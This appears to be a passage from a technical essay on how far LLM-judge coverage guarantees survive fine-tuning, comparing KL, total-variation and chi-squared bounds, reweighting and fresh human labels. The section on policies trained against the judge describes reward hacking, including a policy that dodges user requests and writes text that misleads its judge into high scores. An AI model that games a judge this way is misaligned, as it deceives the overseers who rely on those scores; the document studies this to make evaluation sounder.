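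The measured V can be far below the bound when fine-tuning changes a model unevenly. Suppose fine-tuning moves a model by 67.6 nats on a tenth of prompts and leaves it unchanged on the rest. K is then 6.76 nats, and the Bretagnolle–Huber bound on V is 0.9994. But V is at most 0.1 because the model changes on only a tenth of prompts, so a judge calibrated to 90 percent coverage still has at least 80 percent coverage.

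### When many small changes add up

If fine-tuning instead shifts many tokens slightly, L is a sum of many small terms and roughly follows a normal distribution. Its mean over draws from π is K. The average of e^(−L) over the same draws is 1, because it adds up π0's probabilities, and for a normal distribution this requires a variance of 2K. Over draws from π0, the mean is −K and the variance is the same. The two policies differ most on the event that L is positive, so

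V ≈ 2Φ(√(K/2)) − 1,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The earlier coin example fits this formula, since 0.41 nats gives a V of 0.35.

| K (nats) | V at most, from the better of the two bounds | V if L is normal | 90% judge's guarantee from the bound | Guarantee from the normal V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 68% | 72% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 19% | 38% |
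| 2 | 0.93 | 0.68 | none | 22% |
| 6.76 | 0.9994 | 0.93 | none | none |
| 10 | 0.99998 | 0.97 | none | none |

If V is calculated for a normal L, the guarantee holds up to 5.4 nats instead of 1.66. The film-review model is still beyond that limit, but the formula may describe it fairly well. At 6.76 nats, the formula implies that L has a standard deviation of 3.7 nats, and the noise in the estimates by Amini and colleagues implies about 3.6. This match doesn't prove that L is normal, and V would be below 0.93 if the model moved much further on some prompts than on others.

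The approximation can fail when a few tokens account for most of the shift, a pattern *Sparse but Critical* found in reinforcement learning on mathematics. A developer who has the log-ratios should average them as above instead of using the formula.

### Telling two models apart by their text

Someone who has only the models' text can still find a lower bound on V by training a classifier to tell the two models apart. Suppose it labels a response "tuned" with probability s when the response comes from π, and with probability t when it comes from π0. Being labelled "tuned" is an event, so s − t can't exceed V. The balanced accuracy a, which is the accuracy on a test set with equal numbers from each model, is (s + 1 − t)/2. Therefore

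V ≥ 2a − 1.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a text-embedding model for this task, using 10,000 responses from each source for training and 1,000 for testing. With that many test responses, the standard error of the resulting bound on V is at most about 0.02.

| Sources compared in pairs | Accuracy | V is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.2–99.9% | 0.94–0.998 |
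| Qwen2.5-7B, base and instruct versions | 96.8% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 instruct models of different sizes | 63.1–85.5% | 0.26–0.71 |
| One Llama model with different sampling methods | 50.0–59.6% | 0–0.19 |

The second row is closest to a comparison before and after fine-tuning, although it covers all of Qwen's post-training, not RLHF alone. Sun and colleagues generally had base models continue web text and instruct models answer chat prompts. If they did so here too, some of the 0.94 is due to the difference in prompts. Taken at face value, 0.94 leaves a judge calibrated to 90 percent on the base model with no guarantee on the instruct model, however the developer obtains V.

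Low accuracy doesn't show that two policies are close. One of the sampling methods in the last row was greedy decoding (temperature 0), and ordinary sampling almost never produces the same long response as greedy decoding. The true V is therefore close to 1, but the classifier's best result shows only that it is at least 0.19. Better classifiers also find larger distances. On four base models at once, accuracy rose from 66.0 percent with BERT, an older embedding model, to 87.3 percent with the best embedding model.

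*Beyond Via* (2026) reports accuracies of around 80 to 90 percent at telling which of two language models polished a scientific abstract. This suggests a V of at least 0.6 to 0.8 even when both models start from the same text. These figures are the best test results across several settings, so they are probably slightly too high.

Detecting that a model has changed is much easier than identifying the source of one response. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a statistical test that detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data. The test pools many responses, so V for a single response could still be small. For example, V between one toss of a fair coin and one toss of a coin that lands heads 50.7 percent of the time is only 0.007, but 100,000 tosses are enough to detect the difference.

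### How a judge can survive a large shift

Sun and colleagues also shuffled the words within each response, and the classifier's accuracy barely fell. Much of the difference between the models is therefore in their choice of words, such as a habit of opening with "Certainly!". A judge may do equally well with or without that habit.

The effect of a shift on the judge has an exact formula. Let w be the likelihood ratio π(y)/π0(y), and let F be 1 if the judge fails on a response and 0 otherwise. The failure rate under π is the average of w × F over responses from π0. Since w averages 1 over the same responses,

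failure rate under π = failure rate under π0 + covariance of w and F under π0.

This holds whenever π0 can produce every response that π does. If fine-tuning favours the judge's failures and successes equally, the covariance is zero and coverage stays the same, however large K is.

Suppose π0 opens with "Certainly!" in one response out of 1,000, and the tuned model always does, with the relative probabilities of those responses unchanged. Then K is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and V is 0.999. If the judge fails on 10 percent of π0's responses, whether or not they open with "Certainly!", coverage is still 90 percent after tuning. In the worst case described earlier, where fine-tuning keeps only the responses the judge fails on, coverage is zero at 2.3 nats.

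Gao and colleagues similarly point out that some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without affecting reward, while very small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially.

### Judges applied to models they were not calibrated on

Jung and colleagues tested how well their calibrated judges transfer to new models. They divided the Chatbot Arena data into two sets with no evaluated models in common, calibrated on one and tested on the other, and repeated this for 1,000 random splits. When the target was 80 percent agreement with humans, the judges averaged 80.8 percent and met the target in 90.8 percent of splits. When the target was 90 percent, they averaged 90.1 percent and met it in 90.7 percent of splits. Both success rates are in line with the 90 percent expected without a distribution shift.

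The judges escalated more cases than in the original test. They accepted 72.1 percent of cases at the 80 percent target, down from 79.1 percent, and 55.4 percent at the 85 percent target, down from 63.2 percent.

Chat models are easy to tell apart, so V between the two sets was probably large enough to make any bound on agreement vacuous. But the random splits put strong and weak models in both sets, so the test doesn't show what happens when every new model is stronger than every old one.

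Badshah and colleagues tried a harsher shift, calibrating SCOPE on one benchmark and testing it on another, with a target error rate of 10 percent. The table gives the range of error rates across their four judges.

| Calibrated on | Tested on MT-Bench | Tested on RewardBench | Tested on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 9.8–10.0% | 3.5–5.3% | 7.9–9.9% |
| RewardBench | 15.7–19.3% | 9.8–9.9% | 14.9–20.3% |
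| Chatbot Arena | 9.9–12.2% | 3.8–6.7% | 9.8–10.0% |

RewardBench is easier than the other two, and a threshold calibrated on it is too lenient elsewhere. The smallest judge accepted 24.8 percent of MT-Bench cases with the threshold calibrated on MT-Bench and 59.6 percent with the RewardBench threshold. Its error rate rose from 9.8 to 15.7 percent.

The change in a judge's error rate depends on the direction of the move between two benchmarks, even though V is the same both ways. For Qwen2.5-32B, moving from RewardBench to MT-Bench nearly doubled the error rate to 19.3 percent, while the reverse move cut it to 3.5 percent. The highest error rate, 20.3 percent, still leaves about 80 percent agreement. The prompts and human raters changed along with the responses, so fine-tuning one model, which changes only the responses, might increase errors less than switching benchmarks did.

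Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested judges on a move from older to newer models in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from two that the same model had given to an olympiad-style mathematics problem. They trained some judges on answers from a weaker group of models, which solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and others on answers from a stronger group, which solved 42 to 50 percent.

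Singh and colleagues tested three base models with three training methods each. In all nine settings, judges trained on the weaker group's answers were less accurate on the stronger group's. Training on the stronger group's answers instead improved accuracy on them by up to 7.6 percentage points.

In eight of the nine settings, judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better on those answers than on the weaker models' answers. The stronger models' answers therefore weren't simply harder to judge, and most of the problem seems to be the mismatch between the answers a judge was trained on and the answers it has to assess.

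Bai and colleagues saw a similar decline in 2022 but attributed it to better responses being harder to rank. Their reward model, which they call a preference model, was right on 74 percent of comparisons involving their initial models, 70 percent of those involving responses chosen by rejection sampling (usually the best of 16), and 67 percent of those involving models trained with RLHF. Its accuracy also fell when they kept only pairs in which both responses scored highly. They suggest that such pairs need finer distinctions, have closer scores and are rarer in the training data.

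Best-of-16 has a K of at most 1.84 nats. For a judge that is right 74 percent of the time, the best possible guarantee from K ends at ln(1/0.26), or 1.35 nats. Measured accuracy fell by only 4 points, but the preference model had trained on comparisons from all three sources. A model trained only on the initial comparisons might have done worse on the later ones.

Disagreement among humans can also lower a judge's measured accuracy. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human verdicts per case and found that the share matching the majority was 90.2 percent on cases their judges accepted and 81.5 percent on cases they escalated. If fine-tuning makes two responses similarly good, raters may disagree about which is better, and then no judge can match them all.

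A measure can become useless even when no model is trained to maximize it. ROUGE scores a summary by its word overlap with a reference summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that it agreed with human raters about 57 percent of the time on summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50 percent of the time on summaries from the model tuned with human feedback. Their reward models still agreed with raters 62 percent of the time on the tuned model's summaries.

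Judges can also fail for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's prompt until it matched human labels 80 percent of the time on 15 directories of code. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them only 51.9 percent of the time. The 80 percent figure was not a valid calibration because the developers tuned the prompt and measured its accuracy on the same cases.

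### Policies trained against the judge

When a judge or reward model supplies the training signal, the optimiser favours responses that the judge or model overrates, which tends to make the covariance between w and F positive. Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect by having people compare summaries from their over-optimisation runs with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more optimisation, human preference for them fell while the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the model's predictions became anti-correlated with human preference.

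Gao and colleagues studied the same pattern without the cost of human labels by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, then optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept rising. With g and h as positive constants fitted to the data, the gain in gold score followed

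- best-of-n: √K × (g − h√K)
- reinforcement learning: √K × (g − h ln √K).

The best-of-n curve peaks at √K = g/(2h) and returns to zero at √K = g/h, so best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the K where the gain was largest. For reinforcement learning the factor is e², or about 7.4. The constants depend on the proxy's size and training data, so the K at which optimisation becomes harmful varies between proxies. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same K.

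Bai and colleagues ran a related check by splitting their human comparisons in half and training a preference model on each half. They trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. This method can miss errors that both preference models share. When crowdworkers compared the policies directly, their preferences didn't match the preference models' predictions.

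More recent experiments use language models as judges. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these Qwen3 judges reasoned before giving a score, and others gave one immediately. The researchers then used the Qwen3 judges to train three chat models with up to 8 billion parameters.

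For each judge, the table shows its agreement with the gold judge before policy training and what happened to the gold judge's scores afterwards. The agreement measure is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement beforehand | Gold judge's scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
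| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with scoring rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after an early rise |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Stayed low or fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while the gold judge rated them worse and worse. Larger judges delayed the decline, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Agreement measured beforehand didn't predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement led to falling gold scores, while one whose agreement was almost 4 points lower led to rising ones.

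*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) summarises a mathematics experiment by Zhou that gave a similar result. Policies trained on a judge's verdicts, without access to the correct answers, passed the judge more often but solved no more problems. If a policy solves 70 percent of problems and passes on 90 percent, the judge must be wrongly passing at least 20 percent of the policy's answers. The same errors misled judges from other model families, so switching to another vendor's model as the judge may not fix this.

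*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* also found in its own experiments that weaker judges within a model family tend to be exploited sooner. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) measures exploitation directly by tracking how the correlation between a frozen judge's verdicts and the truth falls during training.

An optimiser can exploit a judge without changing a model's weights. In one automated system described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, the judge gave too much credit for certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the model's prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate containing those keywords, and the scores rose although the boilerplate carried no information.

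The reasoning judges' success in the experiment by Liu and colleagues was also misleading. The researchers read more than 100 responses from one of these policies and found that it consistently avoided the user's request and wrote text that misled the judge into giving a high score. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions several times didn't fix this. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, also beat the baseline in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which put it ahead of Gemini 2.5.

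## What can be measured instead of mean KL?

About 600 human labels on the tuned model's responses are enough to bound a judge's failure rate to within 5 percentage points, at any KL divergence. Cheaper methods use the two models' probabilities or the judge's own scores. Most of these either stop working at roughly the same divergences as the bounds based on mean KL, or rely on an assumption that training against the judge can make false.

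### KL for each prompt

The cheapest change is to record the KL divergence for each prompt, K(x), before averaging. Both policies receive the same prompts, so V is the average of the distances on individual prompts, and

V ≤ average over prompts of √(1 − e^(−K(x))).

Computing the bound at each prompt and averaging the results is never worse than putting the mean KL into the same formula. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound, √(1 − e^(−K)), flattens as K grows, so extra nats on a prompt where K is already large add almost nothing to the bound. Pinsker's bound also flattens, so a developer can use the smaller of the two at each prompt.

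In every row of this table the mean is 6 nats, and the judge had 90 percent coverage before tuning.

| How the shift is spread over prompts | V at most | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 nats on every prompt | 0.999 | none |
| 11.9 nats on half, 0.1 on the rest | 0.61 | 29% |
| 12 nats on half, none on the rest | 0.50 | 40% |
| 60 nats on a tenth, none on the rest | 0.10 | 80% |

In the last row, a developer who can recognise the prompts on which the model's behaviour changed (such as requests the old model refused) can do better by sending them to humans. The judge then handles only the other prompts, where nothing has changed. At worst, all its original failures were on these unchanged prompts, which makes its failure rate there 0.1/0.9, so its coverage is still at least 89 percent.

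Estimating K(x) takes many responses per prompt, because the log-ratio of a single film review varied by about 3.6 nats. Errors in K(x) also don't cancel when the bound is averaged over prompts, because the bound rises more slowly as K(x) grows. Suppose K(x) is 1 nat on every prompt but is estimated as 0 on half of them and 2 on the other half. The Bretagnolle–Huber bound should be 0.80, but averaging over the estimates gives 0.46, which makes the guarantee look much stronger than it is. A developer who kept the log-ratios of individual responses would do better to estimate V from them directly, as described earlier.

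Separate KL figures don't help if tuning shifted the output distribution by several nats on every prompt. A stylistic change, such as a new stock opening phrase, can cause a shift that large.

### Limits on the likelihood ratio

Suppose π never gives a response more than M times the probability that π0 gives it. The responses on which the judge fails can then become at most M times as likely, so

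failure rate under π ≤ Mα.

With α = 0.1, coverage is at least 80 percent when M = 2, and the guarantee falls to zero at M = 10. A limit of M = 2 allows a KL divergence of up to 0.69 nats, but a developer who knew only that K was 0.69 could guarantee just 42 percent coverage.

A developer who knows M can also prepare for the shift by calibrating the judge to a failure rate of α/M instead of α. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, calls this a conservative baseline because the real failure rate is usually far below the target. For 90 percent coverage after a shift with M = 10, the developer needs to calibrate the judge to a failure rate of 0.01 on the reference policy, which takes at least 99 human labels.

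For best-of-n sampling, the limit M is n, because a response can be selected only if it is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times its probability under π0. For best-of-4 and α = 0.1, this guarantees 60 percent, close to the exact worst case of 66 percent.

Nobody knows M for reinforcement learning. The largest ratio may belong to a response that never appears in a sample. A typical continuation from the film-review model already had a ratio of about 860. Limits on single tokens compound over the response, so even if training raises no token's probability by more than 1 percent, a 500-token response can become 145 times as likely.

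*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) builds the limit into the policy. For each response, the method takes the smaller of π(y) and β × π0(y), then divides by the total, ψ, so the probabilities add up to 1. It uses calibration data to choose β for a target level of risk. In the earlier example with three responses, β = 2 cuts the long answer from 0.4 to 0.2. The total is now 0.8, and dividing by it gives 0.25 for a refusal, 0.5 for the short answer and 0.25 for the long one. The largest ratio to π0 falls from 4 to 2.5, which is β/ψ.

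The capped policy can be sampled by drawing responses from π and rejecting any whose ratio r is above β with probability 1 − β/r. This rejects most draws when the two policies are far apart. If the film-review model's log-ratios follow a normal distribution, a cap of β = 2 rejects about 91 percent of draws, and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 raises the largest ratio to about 22. A judge would still need α below 0.005 to keep 90 percent coverage.

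### An average in place of the maximum

The chi-squared divergence, χ², needs no limit on the largest ratio. It is the variance of the likelihood ratio w = π/π0 over responses from π0, which equals the average of w over responses from π, minus 1. Fine-tuning raises the failure rate by the covariance between w and the judge's failures, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. For α up to one half, this gives

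failure rate under π ≤ α + √( χ² × α(1 − α) ).

In the three-response example, the average of w under π is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.08, so χ² is 1.08. The table compares the coverage each measure guarantees for that example.

| Measure | Value | Coverage, α = 0.1 | Coverage, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, with the direct bound | 0.37 nats | 57% | 82% |
| V | 0.3 | 60% | 69% |
| χ² | 1.08 | 59% | 89% |
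| Largest likelihood ratio | 4 | 60% | 96% |

The measures hardly differ at α = 0.1. At α = 0.01 the ratio-based bounds are much tighter, because they limit how far tuning can multiply a small failure rate, while V allows tuning to add the same 30 percentage points to any rate.

Knowing χ² can therefore save labels when the shift is small. To keep 90 percent coverage after a shift of 0.5 nats, a developer who knows only K needs about 3,800 labels. If the log-ratios are normal, χ² is e^(2K) − 1, or 1.72, and a developer who knows this needs only about 190.

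The χ² bound doesn't help with large shifts. χ² is always at least e^K − 1, so the bound reaches zero no later than K = ln(1/α), the same limit as the best bound from K. At 6.76 nats, χ² is at least 860, and in the normal case it is about 740,000. χ² is also very hard to estimate in that case, because half the draws from π have ratios below 860, so the average of 740,000 comes almost entirely from rare responses that a sample will probably miss.

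Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue for using χ² during training, as a penalty in place of KL. They consider a proxy reward whose correlation with the true reward is r on the base policy's outputs. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × ( gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ).

If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 standard deviation and χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. With the same r and a χ² of 860, the proxy would have to rise by more than 17 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any gain in true reward. The theorem also applies when a judge is the proxy, but it concerns the average reward, so it doesn't guarantee coverage.

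The paper's argument against the KL penalty is that it grows only in proportion to the log-ratio. A response that π0 would almost never write adds little to the penalty, so a policy can still gain by producing some nonsense that scores well. The χ² penalty grows exponentially with the log-ratio. In the paper's RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model as the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best χ² penalty 16.94, so the choice of penalty seems to matter much less than having one. The difference between the two is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, which was 0.27. The χ² runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and the χ² penalty worked well over a wider range of coefficients.

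### Reweighting the old labels

A developer can correct for the shift instead of bounding the damage. Ordinary calibration counts every labelled response equally, whereas weighted conformal prediction weights each one by its likelihood ratio, so a response that tuning made twice as likely counts twice. The threshold q is then the smallest gap between judge and human such that responses with gaps up to q carry at least a fraction 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the new response's weight, and the method treats that response's gap as infinite.

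Tibshirani and colleagues showed in 2019 that this restores coverage of 1 − α under covariate shift, as Pournaderi explains. Most applications require estimating the likelihood ratios, but with language models, a developer who has both policies can compute the ratio for any text.

π0 rarely produces the kind of response that π produces. This is a known problem in importance sampling, which estimates an average under one distribution using weighted draws from another. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about e^K draws are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate when the log-ratio stays close to its mean. In that case, a typical response from π is about e^K times as likely under π as under π0. The responses that make up nearly all of π's output therefore have a combined probability of only about e^(−K) under π0, so it takes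 about e^K draws from π0 to see one.

At 6.76 nats, e^K is about 860, and at 10 nats it is about 22,000. K adds up over tokens, so e^K grows exponentially with response length. At 0.01 nats per token, e^K is about 150 for a 500-token response and 22,000 for a 1,000-token one.

A useful interval needs more labels than that. The method can return an interval narrower than the whole scale only if the new response's weight is at most a fraction α of the total. A typical film-review continuation has a weight of about 860, while the labelled responses have an average weight of 1. With α = 0.1, the labelled responses must have a total weight at least nine times that of the new one, which takes roughly 7,800 labels. At 10 nats, it takes about 200,000. With fewer labels, the coverage guarantee still holds, but only because most intervals contain every possible score.

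The e^K rule is rough because Chatterjee and Diaconis's result leaves a margin in the exponent about as large as the typical fluctuation in the log-ratio. For the film reviews that margin is 3.6 nats, so the figure of 860 could be anywhere from 24 to 32,000. Beh, Flayac and colleagues closed this gap in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026). They proved that the estimate converges if and only if the sample size grows faster than the likelihood ratio of almost every response drawn from the target distribution, not just the typical ratio. If the film-review log-ratios are normal, 5 percent of the model's continuations have ratios above about 365,000.

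The guarantee from Tibshirani and colleagues is an average over calibration sets, but a developer has only one set, and uneven weights make its coverage more variable. Pournaderi proves that for any way of setting a single threshold, some pattern of scores makes coverage vary at least as much as if the number of labels had been divided by about 1 + χ². Since 1 + χ² is at least e^K, at 6.76 nats the coverage from a thousand labels can vary at least as much as it would with about one equally weighted label.

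The loss is much smaller when the shift affects few cases. In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup grows from 0.05 percent of the calibration population to 1 percent of the test population. The likelihood ratio reaches 21 in the subgroup, but χ² is only 0.2. Clipping the largest weights also reduces the variation, but it lowers coverage somewhat. Here clipping would lower coverage by about one percentage point at most, because only 1 percent of the test population has a large ratio. For the film-review model in the normal case, clipping the weights at 860 could lower it by 40 points.

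*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested importance weighting on real language models, using 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena and five policies, with GPT-5 standing in for human raters. For policies that differed meaningfully from the original, the effective sample size was less than 1 percent of the actual sample size. Even for a clone of the original policy, where all weights should equal 1, it was only 26 percent. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this to unreliable log-probabilities, so the claim that language models supply exact ratios also needs checking on the system in use.

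Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size to more than 80 percent of the actual sample size, but the weighted estimates ranked pairs of policies correctly 47 percent of the time. Smoothing makes the weights more even but can't add responses that the old model never produced. Generating new responses from each policy and scoring them with a calibrated judge ranked 94 percent of pairs correctly. Landesberg and Narayan think reweighting may still work for short outputs and for nearly identical policies.

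### Comparing scores instead of responses

A judge turns a long response into a single score that most changes in wording don't affect. Whether a conformal set contains the human's verdict depends only on the gap between the judge's score and the human's, so coverage depends only on the distribution of gaps. By the data-processing inequality, the distance between two gap distributions is at most V.

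The distance between the gap distributions can be much smaller than V. In the three-response example, V is 0.3. Suppose the judge is off by one point on refusals and long answers, and exactly right on short answers. A one-point gap then has probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 under π0 and 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 under π, so the distance between the gap distributions is zero and coverage doesn't change.

*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same step to reduce a shift in complex data to a shift in one dimension. It allows every data point to move a little and a small fraction to move anywhere. For the gaps, if all but 5 percent grow by at most 0.2 points, coverage is at least the share of original gaps below q − 0.2, minus 5 percentage points.

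Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, object that total variation distance ignores where two distributions differ. They use the Wasserstein distance W, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If L is the highest density of the calibration gaps, then

change in coverage ≤ √(2LW).

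For L = 1, the bound guarantees a change of at most 5 percentage points only if W is below 0.00125. W is at least the change in the average gap, so if that gap grows by 0.1 on the scoring scale, the bound allows a loss of 45 percentage points or more. The formula also requires a smooth distribution of gaps, so there is no finite L if the judge and the humans both score in whole numbers.

Xu and colleagues reduced the distance in two ways. They reweighted the calibration data to correct for changes in the inputs, and trained the predictor to be less affected by changes in the relation between inputs and labels. On six regression datasets, these steps cut the gap between intended and actual coverage to 3.2 percent, with prediction sets 37 percent smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. None of the datasets involved language, and the test data were always a mixture of sources for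 which the method had labels. A developer could use labelled responses from several earlier checkpoints as the sources, but a newly tuned model might not behave like a mixture of them.

All these distances depend on the gaps, and computing a gap requires the human's score. Anyone who has human scores for the tuned model's responses can count the judge's misses directly, so a method that saves labels has to use the judge's scores alone.

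Correia and Louizos compute the gap for every label the human could have given. The true gap lies between the smallest and largest of these, which gives upper and lower limits on its unknown distribution. But for a judge with a fixed threshold q, the lower limit on coverage counts only responses for which even the largest possible gap is within q, meaning their interval contains the whole scale. If q is 1 on a scale from 1 to 5, there are no such responses, and the guaranteed coverage is zero.

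Correia and Louizos also try narrower limits, calculated using labels drawn at random or from the model's own predictions. These limits usually held in their image-classification tests but are not guaranteed to. Their main results bound the change in coverage averaged over all values of α, so coverage at the one α in use could fall by much more than the average change.

To learn more from unlabelled data, we have to assume that the relationship between judge scores and human labels stays the same after tuning. If 90 percent of the responses that the judge scored 5 deserved it under π0, then 90 percent must still deserve it under π. This is much stronger than the earlier assumption that humans would label the same response in the same way. It can fail because tuning can replace good responses that score 5 with bad ones that also score 5.

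With that assumption, reweighting becomes practical. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to reduce each response to a few features, then weights the labelled data by how common those features are in the current policy's output. A classifier re-estimates the weights at every training step, using new responses but no new labels. On a small synthetic task with GPT-2, the method's intervals contained the true reward 93 percent of the time over the whole of training, against a target of 90 percent. The policy was learning from those same intervals, which put some pressure on the judge, but GPT-2 probably has little ability to exploit a judge.

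Stronger policies break the assumption. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained with non-reasoning judges would have looked excellent from the training judge's scores alone.

### Fresh human labels

A developer can avoid all of these assumptions by drawing responses from the tuned model, having humans label them, and counting how often the judge fails. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true failure rate exceeds the observed rate by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²), where n is the number of independent labelled cases. Keeping that probability to 5 percent takes about 600 labels for a margin of 5 percentage points (t = 0.05), 150 for 10 points, and 3,750 for 2 points.

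This calculation doesn't use K. If the judge fails on 60 of 600 responses, the developer can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is at most 15 percent, whether the model moved by 0.1 nats or 100. The exact binomial calculation lowers that bound to about 12 percent. The result holds even for a policy trained to fool the judge, provided it doesn't also fool the humans.

A developer can also use the same labels to recalibrate the judge. Pournaderi points out that an ordinary conformal set gives less than its stated coverage for about half of calibration samples, since the guarantee holds only on average across them. With 600 new labels and a threshold set for 95 percent coverage, the developer can be 95 percent confident that actual coverage is at least 90 percent.

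Humans need to label only the cases that a selective judge accepts. A judge that accepts a quarter of cases has to process about 2,400 responses to produce 600 accepted ones, but humans still label only 600. The low acceptance rate that made the transferred guarantee so fragile therefore only adds computation here.

Landesberg and Narayan propose a less demanding check for developers who want a model's average score. They fit a correction to the judge's scores on one policy, then use a small labelled sample from each new policy to test whether the corrected scores are still right on average. The correction still worked on three of the four new policies. On the fourth, which was deliberately unhelpful, the corrected scores were too high by 0.31 on average, and the test detected the error. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than a bound on the failure rate, because a small sample can miss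 a real error, and a judge that overrates bad responses and underrates good ones can be right on average.

They also found that in 50 repeated runs, 95 percent confidence intervals computed from raw judge scores never contained the true value. Intervals that corrected the scores and allowed for error in the correction contained it about 95 percent of the time.

Labels used to rewrite a judge's prompt can't also be used to measure its failure rate. One set of labels can be used to choose the best of ten fixed judges, but dividing the 5 percent error allowance among them raises the number of labels needed from 600 to about 1,060.

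Labels also become outdated as training continues, because they describe only the checkpoint that produced the responses. Reweighting can keep them useful for a while. The table shows approximately how many new labels 600 old ones are equivalent to once reweighted, using n/(1 + χ²) and assuming normal log-ratios.

| Further shift since labelling | 600 labels are worth about |
|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 590 |
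| 0.1 nats | 490 |
| 1 nat | 80 |
| 6.76 nats | less than 1 |

A team that trains continuously could label a few responses from each new checkpoint and reweight the recent responses. It would have to replace most of its labels each time the policy moved about another nat in KL.

### When the KL bound is still worth computing

A bound from K works best between adjacent checkpoints. K may already be in the training log, and calculating the bound needs no labels. At 0.01 nats, the direct bound guarantees 86 percent, down from the original 90. Likewise, if a developer has just measured a failure rate of at most 15 percent, the rate is at most about 20 percent at a checkpoint 0.01 nats away. If √K adds across steps, however, ten steps of 0.01 nats can take the model 1 nat from where it started, where the bound guarantees only 31 percent.

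Very short outputs can also stay within range. At 0.01 nats per token, a five-token answer has a K of 0.05 nats, and a judge calibrated to 90 percent stays at or above 79 percent. If the model only answers yes or no, the developer can compute V exactly, without K, by averaging the absolute change in the probability of "yes" over prompts.

Best-of-2 is also within range, but a developer who knows the responses were selected that way gets a better guarantee without using K. The KL bound is therefore useful mainly to someone who knows K but not how the responses were selected.
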